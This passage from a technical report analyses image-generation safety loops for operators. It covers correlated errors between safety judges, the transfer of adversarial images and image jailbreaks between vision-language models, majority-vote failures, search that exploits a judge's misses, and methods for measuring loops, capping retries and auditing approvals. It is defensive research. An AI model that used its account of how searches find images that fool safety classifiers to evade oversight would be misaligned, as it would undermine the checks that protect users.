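A KL penalty doesn't prevent this build-up if it only penalizes change from the previous round's generator. Under the earlier formula, four rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05, which raised the share of missed images to 71%. Penalizing change from the original generator in every round would keep the total change within a fixed limit. The problem gets worse if the company also trains the next judge on the approved images as examples of safe ones, because that judge then learns that harmful captions are acceptable.

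Real generators do not copy their training data exactly, and most prompts have a much lower u, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not predict any particular company's results. The unsafe share rises if misses survive each round more often than safe images, and falls if they survive less often. Suppose people check a random tenth of the approved images before each round and remove every unsafe one. Misses then survive 90% of the time and safe images 95%, so the unsafe share falls to 34% after ten rounds and 6% after fifty, instead of rising to 60% and 92%.

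## Whether an image that fools one judge fools another

An operator can add a second judge and deliver an image only if both approve it. This helps only when the second judge catches images that the first one misses. Suppose each judge misses 5% of unsafe images. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of unsafe images (5% of 5%) get past both. If they always miss the same images, 5% still get past both.

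Most pairs of judges probably fall somewhere in between. The share of unsafe images that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they coincide. With m = 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Unsafe images that both judges miss | First judge's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
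| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even at ρ = 0.2, nearly five times as many unsafe images pass both judges as independence would predict.

A second judge also adds false alarms, or rejections of safe images, which lead to more attempts in a redraw loop. If each judge rejects 5% of safe images and misses 5% of unsafe ones, a single judge divides the odds that an approved image is unsafe by 19, and two independent judges divide them by 361. If the judges' misses have a correlation of 0.4 and their false alarms do too, two judges divide the odds by only 43.

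For judges with different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

It also applies to two calls to the same judge, where ρ is 0 if the judge makes errors at random and 1 if it always repeats its verdict.

### Why altered images transfer between classifiers

Images altered to fool one classifier can also fool others that the attacker never used. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) with establishing this.

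The usual explanation is that classifiers trained on similar data learn similar rules for labeling pictures. If nearly every starfish in their shared training photos lies in blue water, both classifiers may learn to treat blue as evidence of a starfish. A picture that exploits this rule will fool both, even if the two networks store it differently.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with two networks that give the same answer to every picture. The first turns a picture x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and computes its answer as the weighted sum w · φ(x). The second uses a rotated version of those numbers and adjusts its weights to compensate, so any change to the picture affects both answers equally. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first answer shifts by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation, the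 second shift is as likely to go against the attacker's goal as toward it, and it is usually tiny when there are many internal numbers.

The researchers also trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. A pattern added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies they had not used to design it. Patterns added to the classifier's internal numbers mostly failed on the other copies.

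### Mixed results for vision-language models

Vision-language models at first seemed to be an exception. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 openly available models, using images optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the models used to make them, even when one image had to work on eight models at once. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image-reading component or language model with the models used to make the images.

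Images transferred only between closely related models. An image made for one model partly worked on versions trained with additional data, raising a score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. The effect faded as a model received further training. Images optimised on eight close relatives of a model usually raised that model's score almost to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find broader transfer doesn't prove it is impossible.

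Gupta and colleagues later offered an explanation. In many vision-language models, a separate component converts the picture into internal numbers that a language model then processes. Altering the picture therefore acts much like changing those numbers directly, and such a change rarely has the same effect on another network. Consistent with this explanation, image attacks did transfer between models whose internal numbers were arranged similarly enough.

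*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is newer and less reassuring. It reports that altered images raised the scores of several multimodal judges, including safety scores, and that the effect carried over between different ways of asking for a score. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an image that would make a model write harmful answers to many requests, whereas fooling a safety judge only requires getting it to call one picture safe. This simpler error may well transfer more easily from one judge to another.

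Neither study supports pairing a judge with a slightly updated version of itself. Two safety judges built on the same base model could also be very similar, even if different companies trained them.

### Fragile patterns and confusing content

A faint pixel pattern that fools one judge may depend on the details of that model, and if so, a different judge won't be fooled by it. But generating images until a judge approves one rarely produces such patterns. It can more easily produce content that is hard to judge, such as a realistic toy gun or an injury partly hidden by furniture. Such content can confuse any judge because the difficulty is in the picture itself.

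Vision-language models can make the same mistakes on ordinary pictures. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked for questions on which three models were confidently wrong while making little use of the image. It found 11 across three sets of perception questions, and the models converged on the same wrong answers. That number is small, but the search counted only questions that met all of these conditions for all three models.

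People miss different things than models do, so a human reviewer is a useful second judge. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared errors in recognising distorted images and found that one person's mistakes predicted another person's better than they predicted almost any model's. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using images unlike most training data, measured how similar people's errors were to models' errors. It applied the kappa formula, used earlier for agreement between annotators, to whether each answer was right or wrong. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

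For two judges with the same error rate, this kappa equals ρ. If the range held for a human reviewer and a safety judge who each missed 5% of unsafe images, both would miss the same 1.0% to 2.4% of unsafe images. The reviewer would catch at least half of the judge's misses, but far fewer than a reviewer whose errors were independent of the judge's.

Reviewers also disagree about some content. In the *SafeAtlas-VL* comparisons by Wang and colleagues, annotators confirmed the expected order of risk less often when two items were close in risk. A search that moves towards the policy's boundary can therefore find images on which a second judge or person disagrees with the first judge without clearly showing that the first judge was wrong.

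### How often judges share errors

The best measurements of how judges' errors correlate come from language models that judge text. These measurements usually cover all of a judge's errors, not just the unsafe content it misses, so they are only a rough guide to how often two image judges would miss the same unsafe picture.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company.

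That 60% doesn't translate directly into a value of ρ for a safety judge. A safety judge has only two possible verdicts, so two judges that are both wrong about an image always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same image.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

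n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation, ρ, could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the models came from different companies, so buying a second judge from another supplier does not ensure independence.

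More capable judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60. Average accuracy there was only 71%, so some of the shared "errors" may arise because the judges share a view of harm that differs from the labellers'.

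Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller models that anyone can download. These were right only 66% of the time, but the correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller model's was just 0.07. A weaker second judge can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the first judge has m = f = 5%:

| Second judge | Correlation with the first | Unsafe images that both miss | Odds of an unsafe image divided by |
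|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 19 |
| Equally accurate (m = f = 5%) | 0.56 | 2.9% | 32 |
| Weaker (m = f = 20%) | 0.07 | 1.6% | 48 |
| Coin toss (m = f = 50%) | 0 | 2.5% | 19 |

The weaker judge does better than the equally accurate one because it catches more of the first judge's misses. It also rejects a fifth of safe images, so more attempts are needed. The number of misses alone is a poor guide, because the coin toss halves the safe images that pass as well as the unsafe ones, leaving the unsafe share unchanged. The weaker judge would lose its advantage at an error rate of about 30%. The example assumes that misses and false alarms have the same correlations as errors on text.

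In a test with images, a different model also caught more errors than a second call to the same model. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, studied models that click on a requested item in a screenshot. A second, cheaper model flagged 14 of GPT-6.1's 23 wrong clicks by disagreeing with them, whereas a second call to GPT-6.1 flagged four. The cheaper model also flagged more clicks overall. Two models that are both wrong can still click on different places, so disagreement reveals errors more easily here than with a yes-or-no safety verdict.

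Image safety judges can agree well on average and still share misses. *UniSAFE* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B to score the safety of outputs from multimodal models. Their average score correlated at 0.962 with human scores, and the three judges agreed so closely that *UniSAFE* considers any of them a reliable substitute for the whole panel. That may be true for ranking models, but judges that are right about most outputs can agree strongly even if they share their few misses, and a loop would exploit those misses. Some image judges clearly differ, as the Moderation API and the Unsafe Diffusion classifier did in Leng and colleagues' study.

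A judge may also share errors with the generator. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An image generator and a judge built from the same multimodal model could have a similar problem.

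### When a majority vote lowers precision

Combining several judges' verdicts by majority vote works well against random errors, but it can strengthen errors that most of the judges share.

Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen judge approves a particular image. If an odd number k of judges vote, the majority approves that image with probability

B_k(q) = P(more than k/2 of the k judges approve).

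Let T_k be the average of B_k(q) over safe images and F_k its average over unsafe ones. With one judge, T₁ is 1 − f and F₁ is the miss rate. With unlimited attempts, the vote lowers the safe share of approved images compared with a single judge exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

Voting does harm when it raises the approval rate of unsafe images by a larger factor than that of safe ones. It makes each image more likely to get the verdict that most judges would give, so an unsafe image that 80% of judges would approve is more likely to pass than with a single judge, and one that only 10% would approve is less likely to.

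Take a prompt with u = 50% and judges that each approve a safe image 95% of the time and miss 10% of unsafe images on average. In one version, every unsafe image has a 10% chance of fooling each judge. In the other, one unsafe image in eight has an 80% chance and the rest have none. The unsafe share of approved images is:

| Rule | Misses spread evenly | Misses concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9.5% | 9.5% |
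| Majority of three | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 6.9% |

When misses are concentrated, a majority vote raises the miss rate from 10% to 11.2%, a factor of 1.12, and the approval rate for safe images from 95% to 99.3%, a factor of 1.045. Because the miss rate rises by the larger factor, the vote makes the loop slightly less safe. Requiring every judge to approve can't raise the miss rate, since each extra judge can only reject more images. In this example, it lowers the approval rate for safe images to 86%, which a redraw loop can make up for with more attempts.

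Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight language-model judges. On the maths problems in MATH-500, a third of 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. These averages meet the condition for harm, as did 61% of the problems individually, but gains on the other problems offset the losses, and average precision barely changed.

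The result reversed on the science questions in GPQA. Voting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, nine calls instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Whether voting will help therefore depends on how many unsafe images fool most of the judges, which an operator can't tell from the number of judges.

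A panel's majority vote can also be less accurate than its best judge. On Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best judge 71.8%, but on two similar tests the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting each judge by its accuracy hardly helped. Picking the best judge in advance requires labelled examples, which an operator may not have.

Shi and colleagues found a similar limit when models voted on where to click. A vote among three different models was wrong on 12.3% of 600 items, and a vote among three attempts by GPT-6.1 was wrong on 12.7%. Error fell to 9.3% when a model scored and compared the proposed clicks instead. The correct click was often among the proposals even when the vote was wrong.

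### What happens to the other scores during a search

The correlations above are for material that nobody selected to fool the judges. A search guided by one judge may shift the images towards errors that other judges share, or towards errors specific to that judge.

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked several scores while a search optimised one of them. Its main generator, FlexTok, builds a picture from up to 256 pieces of code called tokens. The first tokens settle the general subject, and later ones add detail. At each search step, the system tried ten continuations for each of five partial pictures and kept the five with the highest scores. The judges rated appearance or the match with the prompt, not safety.

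For most of the judges, optimising images for one judge's score also raised many of the other scores, at least at first. The table shows a search on 300 prompts guided by CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Search steps | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.9 | 0.35 | 4.51 |
| 16 | 90.1 | 0.55 | 4.52 |
| 64 | 98.3 | 0.60 | 4.49 |
| 128 | 104.2 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
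| 256 | 111.5 | 0.43 | 4.41 |

Up to 64 steps, ImageReward rose along with CLIPScore. The images probably improved, though both scores could also have risen because they overrate the same flaws. The same two explanations are possible for the gains of the prompt refiner and the steering policy on held-out judges. After 64 steps, CLIPScore kept rising while ImageReward fell, so the search was finding features that CLIPScore overrated and ImageReward did not.

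ImageReward fell more steeply with another generator, Janus. Going from 72 steps to 576 raised CLIPScore from 88.2 to 92.2 but lowered ImageReward from 0.17 to −0.19. More search doesn't always lower ImageReward. Giving FlexTok 25 partial pictures to work with instead of two raised CLIPScore from 86.4 to 101.7 and ImageReward from 0.33 to 0.61.

A judge that checked fixed rules, such as the number and position of objects, seemed harder to exploit. It gave its top score once an image met every rule, so further searching could not raise the score. Further searching also can't improve the result once a safety judge that returns only a verdict has approved an image, but a search can still reach approval by exploiting the judge's errors.

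Gao, Rezaei and colleagues also combined eight judges by rank, much as Ma and colleagues had combined three. The combination had the best average rank across all the scores. It reached 67% on a test of whether pictures contained the requested objects, colours and positions. ImageReward alone also reached 67%, compared with 57% without any search.

With a second judge in the loop, the search has to find an unsafe image that both judges approve. If each judge misses 5% of unsafe images and ρ is 0.4, about one unsafe image in 47 passes both, compared with one in 20 for a single judge, so a random search needs more than twice as many unsafe candidates, on average, to find a miss. But if the shared misses have something in common, such as a harmful caption, a guided search or a training run can still learn to produce them.

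## Measuring a loop and limiting what it misses

To find out whether a particular loop outputs images that its judge wrongly approves, an operator can run the same prompts through several kinds of loop and have people label the images. Published error rates are not enough to determine this, because the result depends on the loop's combination of prompts, generator and judge.

### Running the same prompts through each loop

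The experiment needs prompts of known risk. For each prompt, the operator generates 30 images, and reviewers label 20 of them under the written policy to estimate u. The operator then sorts the prompts into three bands: rarely, sometimes and nearly always unsafe. The bands are rough, since even if all 20 images are safe, that shows only that u is probably below 14%.

The same 30 images can be used to test three of the four loops. Once the judge has scored them all, block and stop takes the first image, redrawing takes the first approved one, and best-of-N takes the highest-scoring of the first N. Replaying the stored images with limits of 1, 3, 10 and 30 requires no new images. Stroebl and colleagues replayed their stored programs 1,000 times in random order, which averages out the effect of the order but adds no new evidence. A revision loop needs new images because each of the judge's objections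 changes what the generator makes next.

All other generation settings should stay the same across attempts. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image generation, reused the same noise seeds in every configuration so that the results would be directly comparable. Cutting the number of denoising steps to 16 raised the rate of images flagged by NudeNet, the nudity detector, by about 10% on average. If a loop saved time by using fewer steps on retries, u would rise with the attempt number, and an evaluator might wrongly attribute the rise to the judge.

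Reviewers label every image that any loop delivers, without seeing the judge's verdict, the kind of loop or the attempt number. They also need to label a sample of rejected images, because the miss rate depends on how many unsafe images the judge caught. Reviewers' errors matter when misses are rare. If 1% of approved images are unsafe and reviewers mislabel 1% of the safe ones as unsafe, the measured unsafe share is about 2%. A second reviewer should check every image that the first labels unsafe, along with a sample of the rest.

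The reference labels can also be systematically wrong. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 programming tasks because every program that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. This was mainly because the extended tests were faulty. If reviewers reject every image the judge approved for one prompt, the operator should check whether the policy is ambiguous before attributing the errors to the judge.

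### Why the judge's approval rate cannot be the outcome

If a loop delivers only approved images, the judge's approval rate for its output is always 100%, so it doesn't measure safety. The approval rate per attempt isn't a good measure either, because it rises both when the images become safer and when the judge misses more of the unsafe ones.

In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, the larger refiner accepted an image for 36.8% of prompts when allowed one round and 89.0% when allowed three. The share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell only from 19% to 16%. Stroebl and colleagues make a similar point about programs. They found errors that they would have missed if they had used the same tests as both judge and benchmark.

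Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's approval rate using error rates estimated from human labels. In the notation used here, the correction is

safe share = (approval rate − m) / (1 − f − m).

If the judge approves 10% of unsafe images (its miss rate, m) and rejects 5% of safe ones (f), an approval rate of 52.5% means that half of the images are safe. But if a revision loop has moved towards images on which the judge's miss rate is 40%, the same approval rate means that only 23% are safe. Using error rates from ordinary images would assume that the loop doesn't change the miss rate, when the experiment is supposed to test whether it does.

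*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where two language models answered biology questions, and the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Using the same error rates to correct both models' results could make the less accurate model appear better, with apparent confidence. Each loop therefore needs its own human labels to estimate the judge's error rates.

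### Telling the causes apart

The operator should still record the scores from both the loop's judge and a held-out judge, and compare them with the human labels. If only the loop's judge gives higher scores, with no improvement in the held-out scores or human labels, the loop is probably exploiting errors specific to its judge. If both judges' scores improve but the human labels don't, the two judges probably share the errors.

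Breaking the human labels down by attempt number and by prompt gives the main test:

| Cause | All prompts together | Each prompt separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misses | Unsafe share of approved images is the same on every attempt | The same |
| Sorting by prompt | Unsafe share rises with the attempt number | The same on every attempt |
| Search towards errors | Unsafe share may rise or fall | In best-of-N, the unsafe share of winners rises with N. In a revision loop, the judge misses more of the unsafe images after revision than before |

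In a plain redraw loop, the unsafe share for a single prompt has to stay level across attempts, apart from chance. If it rises by more than chance would explain, something besides the noise is changing between attempts. One prompt rarely produces enough approved images to show a trend, so the analysis has to compare attempts within each prompt and then combine the results across prompts.

The miss rate may also rise after revision because revision repairs the obvious cases first and leaves the subtle ones, as probably happened with Han and Lee's steering policy. To check, the operator can run the revision loop once with judge A and once with judge B, then have both judges score all the images. If each judge misses a larger share of the unsafe images from its own loop than from the other's, the loops are selecting for errors specific to their judges. If both judges do worse on both sets, either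 the remaining images are harder to judge or the loops have selected for errors that the judges share.

### How many images to label

If a share r of approved images is unsafe, a random sample of n approved images contains no unsafe ones with probability (1 − r)^n. For r = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%. Finding no unsafe images in a sample of 300 therefore means the unsafe share is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a sample of n with no unsafe images, this upper bound is about 3/n. One unsafe image among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

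A reported rate of zero can therefore be weak evidence that the true rate is near zero. If OpenAI's 0.00% for extremism came from only 39 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Comparing two loops takes many more images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between unsafe shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each loop needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

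| Unsafe shares to tell apart | Approved images per loop |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

These numbers hold only if the images are independent, but images from the same prompt tend to be safe or unsafe together. With ten images per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% would take about 8,600 images per loop, from 860 prompts. Using more prompts with fewer images each would reduce the number of images to label.

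Running the same prompts through both loops can reduce the number of prompts needed. OpenAI compared its models this way, using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two systems' outcomes differed. The gap between 1.09% and 1.64% was still not statistically significant.

Replacing most of the human labels with corrected verdicts from a judge doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide took about 200 human labels, and that interval is still far too wide to tell 1% from 2%.

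### Setting a retry cap

A cap on attempts is the simplest protection, and an operator can calculate one without knowing how risk varies between prompts. Let b be the share of requests that end in an unsafe image when the system makes only one attempt. In a redraw loop, the share within N attempts is at most N × b, because no later attempt can add more unsafe deliveries than the first. Iyengar proves a similar bound on the harm that wrongly accepted answers can do. If the operator will accept an unsafe image on at most a share t of requests, the cap is

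N = t / b, rounded down.

With t = 0.2% and b = 0.1%, the system can make two attempts. But b is an estimate, and showing that it is no higher than 0.1% takes about 3,000 first attempts without an unsafe delivery. The bound doesn't cover revision loops, because a revised prompt can be more likely to produce a miss than the original.

An overall limit can hide a very bad last attempt. Suppose that 1% of prompts always produce unsafe images and the rest never do, and that the judge misses 10% of unsafe images and rejects 5% of safe ones, independently each time. For a million requests:

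| Attempt | Safe images approved | Unsafe images approved | Unsafe share, this attempt | Unsafe share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 940,500 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 2nd | 47,025 | 900 | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 3rd | 2,351 | 810 | 26% | 0.27% |
| 4th | 118 | 729 | 86% | 0.35% |

An overall limit of 0.3% would allow a third attempt, even though a quarter of the images approved on that attempt are unsafe. A limit of 2% on each attempt would stop the loop after the second. Users would then receive 810 fewer unsafe images, but also 2,351 fewer safe ones.

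### Treating rejections as evidence

The operator can also vary the cap by prompt, stopping once the rejections make it too likely that the prompt is risky. In the example with a million requests, the probability that a prompt is one of the unsafe 1% rises to 15% after one rejection and 77% after two. A prompt that is more likely to be unsafe from the start, perhaps because it asks for something close to what the policy forbids, would reach the stopping point after fewer rejections.

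This rule penalises users with harmless prompts whose images the judge often wrongly rejects. If the judge rejects half of a safe prompt's images, a user limited to two attempts gets nothing a quarter of the time. Software that resubmits failed requests can also easily defeat the rule by accident, because each resubmission restarts the count. To prevent this, the operator has to count rejections across similar requests from the same account, which requires storing more information about users.

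For biological risks, OpenAI already uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and it suspends some of the accounts involved. The system card doesn't report how much these measures reduce misuse.

### Changing the request

In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) tested a capped loop that changes the prompt instead of generating another image from the same one. A language model proposes rewrites of the user's prompt and looks for one that it rates as safe and that stays close to the original. The generator makes an image from that rewrite, and a vision-language judge checks it. If the judge rejects the image, the system returns to the user's prompt and looks for another rewrite.

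The loop took 1.78 attempts on average, and the judge approved an image for 96.4% of prompts. Without rewriting, the judge approved only 4.4% of images from a sample of 1,000 unsafe prompts. Even if all those prompts had the same chance of approval, redrawing without rewriting would have taken about 23 attempts on average.

The drawback is that users may not get what they asked for. The instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if that changes the mood of the original. In one set of examples, several rewrites of a prompt about xenophobic graffiti produced murals of happy, diverse communities, which would be no use for illustrating an article about racism. However, the system left 97.7% of ordinary photo captions unchanged.

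When the attempts run out, *SPOT* delivers the last image even though the judge rejected it. This happened for 3.6% of prompts, and Q16 or NudeNet flagged about 4% of images in the main test. If the 4% covers all delivered images, the flagged share of approved images could be between almost zero and about 4%. Refusing those requests would remove this uncertainty but leave 3.6% of prompts without an image.

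Changing the request works best when the change removes the harm. Zhao and colleagues warn that their switch to an illustrated style only dilutes inappropriate content and cannot replace the earlier checks on the prompt.

### Limiting feedback and auditing approvals

A guided search is much slower when the judge returns only a verdict and no score, as the attacks on image classifiers showed. The operator can also hide the score from its own software, for example by giving the prompt rewriter the rule an image broke but not how close the image came to passing. Hiding the score has no effect on a redraw loop, which never uses it. It also makes false alarms harder to fix, because users and developers learn less about what went wrong.

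If the judge's verdict on the same image can vary, storing the first verdict prevents anyone from resubmitting the image until it passes. But a false alarm then becomes permanent unless a person reviews it.

A held-out judge can check approved images cheaply and send disagreements to reviewers, but engineers have to keep its ratings out of decisions about the loop's design. If they try 50 versions of a loop and keep the one that the held-out judge rates safest, they are selecting for that judge's errors too. The operator also has to repeat the human audit whenever the generator changes. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker language model using 19 scoring models with fixed thresholds. For 16 of the 19, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each language model's right answers passed, the stronger model's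 wrong answers passed more often for only nine.

Human reviewers find the most unsafe images per image checked when they focus on late approvals. In the example with a million requests and a cap of three, reviewers who checked every image approved on the second or third attempt would see 5% of the approved images and 63% of the misses. They would find one unsafe image in every 30 they checked, compared with one in 940 among images approved on the first attempt. But human review causes delay, reduces privacy and exposes reviewers to disturbing pictures. For a service that makes billions of images a week, even 5% is far too many to check by hand.

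It is unclear whether anyone has tested hidden scores, limits based on repeated rejections or human review of late approvals in an image safety loop. An operator can still check whether late approvals deserve extra attention by auditing equal numbers of approvals from each attempt. If a quarter of third-attempt approvals are unsafe, a random sample of 11 has about a 96% chance of including at least one unsafe image. If late approvals are no worse than early ones, reviewers would do better to check a random sample of all approvals.
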